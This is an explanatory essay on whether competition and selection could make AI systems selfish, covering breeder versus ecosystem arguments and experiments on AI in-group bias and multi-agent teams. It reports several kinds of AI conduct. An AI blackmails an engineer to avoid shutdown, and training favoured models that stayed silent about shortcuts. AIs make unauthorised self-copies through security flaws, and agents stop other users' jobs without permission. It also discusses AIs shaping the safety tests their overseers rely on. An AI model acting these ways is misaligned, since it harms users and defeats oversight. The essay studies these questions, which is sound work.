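Shortcuts could earn a high score and mentioning them could lower it, so training favoured silence about them, whether or not the model was selfish. But this was a small training run that wasn't part of any production model, and training one model is different from selecting among many. Taking shortcuts is also very different from seeking power. Google noticed the problem and gives it as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning. Boudry and Friederich would expect a competent breeder to respond this way.

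Anthropic's work on its Claude models shows that an AI's behaviour depends heavily on what its developers select for. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI could, for example, blackmail an engineer to avoid shutdown. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in very similar dilemmas cut misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also showed the AI reasoning well about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%. A much smaller set of examples, in which a user faces the dilemma and Claude gives advice, worked as well as the best of the larger sets and led to better behaviour on a broader assessment.

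Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on dilemmas resembling the blackmail test, and the model almost never resorted to blackmail when tested. But it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training. A developer who selects for good results on a known test may therefore get an AI that behaves well on little else, and may no longer be able to use the test to detect the problem.

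Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on stories about admirable AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave. The resulting improvement persisted through later reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for what it does. This is mildly encouraging for people who fear that competition will erode good behaviour, but one company's training puts much less pressure on that behaviour than years of competition between firms would.

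### Breeders and ecosystems

In April 2026, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels discussed this question in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*. Their abstract, which appears in The Living Library's *Evolvable AI*, distinguishes "breeder" scenarios, in which breeders set the criteria for success and control reproduction, from "ecosystem" scenarios, in which selection arises without anyone imposing it. One example of an ecosystem is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copied themselves and competed for memory and processing time. Parasites evolved in it, followed by parasites of those parasites.

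Boudry and Friederich had already drawn much the same distinction between domesticated AIs and AIs that "go feral". They also conceded that AIs that copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing power and money could evolve as Hendrycks fears and put human societies in grave danger. The dispute is over how close this is and how much protection breeding provides until then.

Müller, Steels and Szathmáry argue that farmers select for traits such as the taste of milk, which don't affect how controllable the animals are, whereas developers select AIs for cognitive ability, which could affect how controllable the AIs are. Boudry replies that chess programs have far surpassed every grandmaster without becoming harder to control. This is a weak example, because a chess program can only choose moves in a game, whereas companies want AIs that can act in the world.

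The three also point out that anyone can copy and modify a model once a company has published its weights (its learned numbers). Boudry considers this still a form of breeding, but with many breeders. He compares them to medieval farmers, who bred crops and dogs without a central plan, and argues that people with varied tastes should produce varied AIs instead of one selfish type. That is a good answer if the breeders want different things, but Hendrycks worries that competition will make them want the same things, such as low costs and few scruples. When breeders do choose harmful traits, Boudry blames human intentions and not blind evolution, which may be right but doesn't reduce the harm to the victims.

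Boudry condensed his answers into a letter, *Domesticated, not feral*, which the journal published in July 2026. In *Reply to Boudry*, Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026) argue that breeding can still go wrong, because developers will have to judge complex AIs by their outward behaviour and may miss rare catastrophic failures. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves without explicit prompting, and have exploited security flaws to make unauthorised copies. They accept that these abilities did not evolve, but think the abilities could allow an ecosystem to form. Given the stakes, they want regulation before the danger is certain.

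In *What Does AI Want?*, Boudry answers that precaution can also do harm, as when opposition to nuclear power prolonged the use of dirtier fuels. He accepts the point about outward behaviour, but notes that breeders judged animals by it for millennia. He denies that today's language models really deceive, because the success of a deployed model's deception has no effect on its future spread. The claim about spread is too strong, because companies decide which models to keep partly by how they appear to behave, so a model that hides its faults may stay in use longer.

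Despite these disagreements, Boudry supports a ban on releasing self-replicating AIs. Both sides recognise that incomplete attempts to wipe them out would favour those best at escaping, much as antibiotics favour resistant bacteria. Boudry expects a lasting arms race, like the one between computer viruses and antivirus software, in which obedient AIs help track down uncontrolled ones. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, Rana and Singh (2026) find the distinction between breeders and ecosystems useful but say regulators need measurable thresholds to apply it.

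### AIs that help to build AIs

AI development is still mostly like breeding, with people choosing which AIs spread, but AIs now do much of the developers' work. Estep cites Anthropic's figure that by May 2026 Claude had written more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, up from low single digits before February 2025. Anthropic said AI could not yet design and develop its own successor without people. Google likewise reported in October 2026 that some parts of AI research were becoming automated but humans remained involved.

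Even when AIs write code, people still make the main decisions about which AIs to train and release, and customers choose which to use. But this control could weaken without anyone formally giving it up. For example, if AIs write the safety tests, run them and summarise the results, the people who approve a release depend on what the AIs show them.

Estep thinks agency is already passing to AIs in another way. Human controllers protect AI systems from interference, improve them and acquire money and computing power for them. Theorists feared that an AI would seek these things for itself, but it doesn't need a drive to acquire resources if its owners acquire them for it.

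Boudry and Friederich argue that even AIs in charge of their own development would plan it, so selection still wouldn't be blind. But an AI's foresight would protect people only if the AI cared about them. Dogs are docile because their breeders wanted docile dogs, and an AI that bred its successors would likewise give them the traits it preferred. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, Szathmáry's institute, Müller and his co-authors want human control over AI reproduction to be centralised and complete. Once a company has published a model's weights, that kind of control is very hard to recover.

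### Breeding groups of AIs

Human control doesn't rule out group selection, as Muir's hens show. Companies could likewise select whole teams of AI agents, keeping the teams that perform best and modelling new ones on them. Agents that undermined one another would lower their team's performance, so this selection should favour cooperation within teams. It may work especially well on teams of copies of one model, since Muir's quail responded much better to selection when their cage mates were kin.

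Whether such teams also cooperate with people depends on what the company rewards. Suppose one team earns a company $110 a day but does $30 of harm to people outside it, while another earns $100 and harms nobody. The agents within each team may cooperate equally well. A company that ranks teams by earnings will copy the first team. If it had to pay for the harm, the first team would earn it only $80, and it would copy the second.

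A firm could also ask people to rate how well each team treats them, but a team might then earn good ratings by hiding the harm it does. The firm would need to look for harm that the teams don't report, and have a reason to act on what it finds. Boudry and Friederich count liability laws among the pressures that can keep a competitive industry safe. Such laws would give the firm a reason to act, as long as someone could trace the harm to the firm.

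## Who belongs to the cooperating group

Selection between groups can make the members of a group cooperate, whoever they are. Hendrycks expects the members to be AIs, because groups that include humans will be less competitive and because AIs will see one another as their own group. But humans might be worth including, or AIs might side with the people they work for against other AIs.

### What humans add and what they cost

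According to Condorcet's jury theorem, a majority vote can be more accurate than any single voter's judgement, so AIs might want humans in their groups for their different opinions. Hendrycks thinks this may well happen at first. But once AIs surpass people in every kind of thinking, he expects all-AI groups to have a substantial advantage. He compares including humans at that point to adding toddlers to a jury of adults, which would not improve its judgement.

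Toddlers would make a jury worse only if they were very poor judges and their votes counted as much as anyone's. Suppose three adults vote independently and are each right 80% of the time. Their majority verdict is right 89.6% of the time. Adding two jurors who guess at random would lower this to 82.4%, but adding two who are right 70% of the time would raise it to 90.8%, even though they are worse judges than the adults. A jury that weighted votes by reliability could ignore the guessers.

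So a weaker member can still strengthen a group if it adds more than it uses. Suppose ten AIs produce 10 units each, and ten humans working with them add 2 units each. The table shows the group's total output after subtracting what the humans use.

| | AIs with humans | AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| Each human uses 3 units | 90 | 100 |
| Each human uses 1 unit | 110 | 100 |
| Each human uses 3 units, but humans control an input that the AIs need | 90 | 60 |

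In the first two cases, the AIs are five times as productive as the humans, but they do better alone in one case and worse in the other. In the third, each AI makes only 6 units without the input, so the AIs would lose more by leaving than they do by supporting the humans.

The third case best describes the present. People own the chips and data centres, pay for the electricity and decide which models run. This would change if AIs could run power stations and chip factories themselves and obtain money and property without people's consent. Hendrycks's proposal to design AIs so that they can't function without human wellbeing would recreate the third case.

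Even in the second case, the AIs might exclude humans, because they might have a better use for what the humans consume. Suppose that each unit spent on computing power brings in 3 units. The AIs could then spend the humans' 10 units on computing and finish with 120, compared with 110 if they kept the humans. Humans could lose their place this way without becoming less productive, because better AIs would earn more from the same computing power. But the return on computing should fall as AIs buy more of it. If it fell below 2 units, the humans would be worth keeping again.

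Firms complicate the calculation because they exist partly to pay their owners. Suppose two businesses of equal size each earn 10% a year on their capital. One pays half its earnings to human owners, while the other has no human owners and reinvests everything. After 20 years the second will be about 2.5 times as large as the first. Human ownership therefore protects people only if governments stop businesses without human owners from competing, or tax them heavily enough to remove their advantage.

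### Humans and AIs as one unit of selection

Firms and states are already groups of humans and AIs that compete with one another. The evolutionary biologists Paul Rainey and Michael Hochberg (2025) think the partnership could go much further. In *Could humans and AI become a new evolutionary individual?*, they ask whether humans and AIs could become so interdependent that natural selection would act on them as a single unit. Bownds (2025), in a blog post of the same title, takes them to suggest that competition between cultures could become competition between hybrids of culture and AI.

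Their main precedent is the origin of complex cells. Two kinds of microbe, an archaeon and a bacterium, once reproduced separately. They formed a partnership, and eventually neither could reproduce without the other. This kind of union requires that neither partner can spread unless the other does. It doesn't require the kinship that Hendrycks says humans and AIs lack, since the two microbes weren't close relatives.

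Dependence alone doesn't create such a unit. Rainey (2026), in *Autogenic transitions in individuality*, says that human-AI combinations would themselves have to vary, reproduce, pass on their traits and differ in their success. In effect, he applies Lewontin's conditions to the partnership instead of to each partner.

Rainey describes three ways in which humans and AIs might move towards this:

- Large AI systems could shape human life for generations without reproducing. They would affect which people succeed, but wouldn't produce a line of descendants that combined humans and AIs. Rainey thinks today's language models broadly fit this description.
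- AIs could reproduce and evolve on their own, then form lasting partnerships with humans. The partners' interests might still conflict, so each would need ways to punish cheating or choose better partners.
- Children could inherit AIs from their parents. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, imagines a society that copies algorithms from the parents' devices to devices assigned to their children.

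AI systems may already influence human reproduction. heise online's *Are humans and AI merging to form an "evolutionary individual"?* reports that Rainey and Hochberg point to the effect of these systems on how people choose partners. But this influence belongs to the first route, which by itself doesn't make humans and AIs a single unit.

Rainey considers inheritance by children the clearest candidate for a new kind of individual. It would give the AIs a strong reason to serve their families, because an AI line that left its family without descendants would die out too. This protection would fail if the AIs could also spread by copying themselves to other people's devices. It would develop slowly, since a human generation takes decades and companies replace their AI models within months or a few years.

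Businesses could change faster. They vary and compete, but, as Rainey notes, they don't ordinarily reproduce. Suppose a delivery company stored its routines, training methods and knowledge in an AI system. Its owners could copy the system to another city and hire new staff there, and the new company would closely resemble the old one. Competition could then select among whole combinations of business and AI, favouring those that produced the most successful copies.

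This would be group selection with humans inside the group, but Rainey doesn't expect it to be comfortable for them. Businesses would probably select, train and keep people according to how well they complied with the AI's routines and decisions. He also warns that the partners in a new individual don't necessarily share control. In the complex cell, the archaeon gave rise to the nucleus, which regulates the cell, while the bacterium became the mitochondrion, which supplies energy and has lost most of its genes. Humans could end up in the mitochondrion's position even though they created AI.

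Comparing workers to mitochondria may be too optimistic, because a cell can't easily replace its mitochondria and passes them on when it divides. A business can replace its employees, and its owners can copy its AI without taking any employees along. Employees would therefore stay only while they added more than they cost, which is the same condition Hendrycks gives. Rainey describes a way for humans to belong to the winning group, but their place is secure in only some versions of it.

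According to the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Biology's *Between Cooperation and Convergence*, the outcome depends on whether societies guide how AI is integrated towards cooperation. A society could, for example, require that people keep the final say in companies run largely by AI. But a company or country that dropped this requirement might gain an advantage, so the rule would need to cover competing companies and countries.

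### Where AIs might draw the line

Hendrycks writes in his lecture slides, more bluntly than in his paper, that AI agents "will have in-group bias towards other AI agents" and that humans will suffer from being excluded. But he also remarks that agents with dissimilar information may compete, which suggests that there could be many groups of AIs. These groups might be model families, such as Claude and GPT, or rival firms that each include people and AIs.

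These possibilities lead to different behaviour. Suppose a company's purchasing AI has to choose between two suppliers, one that uses a copy of the same model and another that uses a different model but charges less. An AI loyal to its own model family would favour the first supplier, while one loyal to its employer would choose the second. An AI loyal to AIs in general would have no reason to prefer either, but might avoid a supplier run by humans.

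Companies that use AIs have a reason to choose ones that are loyal to them. A company that noticed its purchasing AI overpaying other AIs would probably replace it. Favouritism towards other AIs could survive if it was too slight to notice, or if every available model had it.

Model families may not have clear boundaries either. Hendrycks thinks an agent would make varied successors instead of exact copies, because a competitor could exploit a weakness that all the copies shared. The more the successors differed, the less reason each would have to sacrifice for the others.

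### Experiments on favouritism

The experiment closest to the purchasing example found that AIs favour AI-written sales pitches. In *AI–AI bias*, Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025) gave language models two descriptions of the same item, one by a person and one by a language model, and asked which item they would recommend. The items were 109 products, 100 scientific papers and 250 films. The models included GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and three models with published weights. The researchers showed each pair in both orders because some models tended to pick whichever description came first.

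When GPT-4 had written the AI version, language models chose it 89% of the time for products, 78% for papers and 70% for films. People who didn't know which version was which chose it 36%, 61% and 58% of the time. When GPT-3.5 had written the text, the gap was smaller for papers and disappeared for films.

The models may have preferred the AI descriptions because they were better. The human choices are meant to test this, but they came from only 13 research assistants, with six judging each type of item. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) add in *Reply to Yu et al.* that experts had typically written the human product descriptions and abstracts. This makes it less likely that the models were rejecting careless writing, though expert writers can still be worse than GPT-4 at describing a product.

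Even if the bias is real, it isn't clearly a preference for AIs, because nobody told the models who had written each description. Laurito and colleagues suggest a halo effect, in which a model's familiar style makes the item seem more attractive to another model. A person who had a language model write the description would benefit just as much. Such an effect would most likely be a by-product of how developers train models to write, not a result of selection among AIs.

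Such a bias could still exclude people. Laurito and colleagues warn of a "gate tax", in which people would have to pay for a good language model to get fair treatment from AI buyers. If AI agents did much of the buying and selling, humans who dealt with them directly could gradually lose business. This would resemble the outcome Hendrycks predicts, but it wouldn't require any AI to recognise other AIs as its group.

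*When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests group loyalty more directly. It adapts a classic psychology experiment in which people favour their own group even when an experimenter has assigned the groups arbitrarily. Wang and colleagues divided 64 AI agents into two groups and had them choose among 13 ways to divide points between two recipients. Giving more to one recipient always meant giving less to the other.

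When both groups consisted of AIs, the agents favoured their own in all three versions of the task, which varied how much the other group lost for each point an agent's own group gained. But when Wang and colleagues told the agents that the other group was entirely human, the agents divided the points about evenly.

The agents discriminated against other AIs and treated humans more fairly, which is nearly the opposite of what Hendrycks predicts. Wang and colleagues think the favouritism comes from patterns in human writing, and that a separate norm the models learned suppresses it when they deal with humans. They also found the norm fragile, since the bias could return when agents were unsure whether they were dealing with real people. This matters because an AI on the internet often can't tell whether it is dealing with a person.

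Earlier work supports the idea that the bias comes from training text. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2024) had 77 language models complete sentences with openings such as "We are". Nearly all the base models, which developers haven't yet trained to follow instructions, wrote favorably about their own group and unfavorably about others, as did some of the models with further training. Models can learn this bias from human writing without competing in groups, so in-group bias in an AI isn't evidence that group selection produced it. It also doesn't show which group the AI will count as its own.

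### Experiments on teams and users

A few words in an AI's instructions can create a team. In *Super-additive Cooperation in Language Model Agents* (Tonini and Galke, 2025), six copies of one model played the repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Tonini and Galke ran the tournament under three conditions, five times each, with three small models. In one condition, every agent played for itself. In another, the agents formed two teams of three and played only against the other team. In the combined condition, they played against teammates as well as opponents and had to seek high scores for both themselves and their team.

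| Share of moves that were cooperative | Qwen3 | Phi4 | Cogito |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every agent for itself | 22% | 21% | 50% |
| Matches against the other team only | 23% | 13% | 59% |
| Matches against teammates and opponents | 32% | 43% | 55% |

Qwen3 and Phi4 cooperated most in the combined condition, mainly because they cooperated with teammates. Cogito didn't follow this pattern and did worst on questions about the game. Tonini and Galke conclude that competition between groups can encourage cooperation within them, as some researchers believe it did in humans.

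The scoring offers a simpler explanation, since a match between teammates added 6 points per round to the team's total if both cooperated, 5 if only one did and 2 if neither did. An agent told to raise its team's score therefore had reason to cooperate with a teammate, whether or not rivalry influenced it. The experiment involved no selection, because the models' weights stayed fixed and winning teams left no successors. It does show that copies of the same model can treat one another differently when their instructions put them on different teams.

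Some of the cooperation may have reached outsiders. Agents didn't know whom they were facing in the first round of a match, yet in the combined condition Qwen3 cooperated in 39% of first rounds and Phi4 in 43%, compared with 26% to 29% in the other two conditions. But two of an agent's five possible partners were teammates, so it may have cooperated only in case it was facing one of them.

More realistic tests suggest that the boundary can fall between the people whom AIs serve. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared a single AI agent serving several users with a team in which each user had their own agent. It tested five recent models in 77 scenarios where users had to share something scarce, such as computing time, clinic appointments or the budget for a group meal.

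In one set of scenarios, 4 to 16 researchers shared a computing budget too small for all their jobs. A single agent running on Claude Opus 5 achieved 64% of the best possible result, but a team of Opus 5 agents that could message one another achieved only 30%. Claude Sonnet 5 achieved 32% as a single agent and 12% as a team. Agents running on GPT and Qwen models stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission an average of 3.9 to 7.1 times per run. Sonnet 5 agents did so 0.59 times per run, and Opus 5 agents never did.

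Agents also overrode other people's wishes when arranging group meals and trips, for example by removing a dish another user had asked for. This happened at least once in 65% to 77% of runs, depending on the model. In these cases an agent could harm another agent's user while acting for its own user, so AIs don't necessarily cooperate against humans when they meet.

Not all of this is rivalry. As the number of teams sharing a computing budget grew from 4 to 16, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that did anything fell from 66% to 10%. Runs in which agents interfered with others' jobs usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without interference, perhaps because at least one agent made a decision. In the group bookings, an agent often completed the order before reading another user's request.

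Simple changes reduced these failures. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed bookings by Opus 5 teams and blocked checkout until the agent had read its messages. The teams then honoured the request in 73% of cases, compared with 46% in reruns without the block. In the clinic, clearer instructions raised the Opus 5 team's success rate from 70.5% to 95.3%, above the single agent's 84.3%. These results suggest that the failures came from poor coordination and from how designers assign agents to users, not from an inborn loyalty among AIs. But Paliskara and colleagues caution that nobody may be able to impose such rules when strangers' agents meet.
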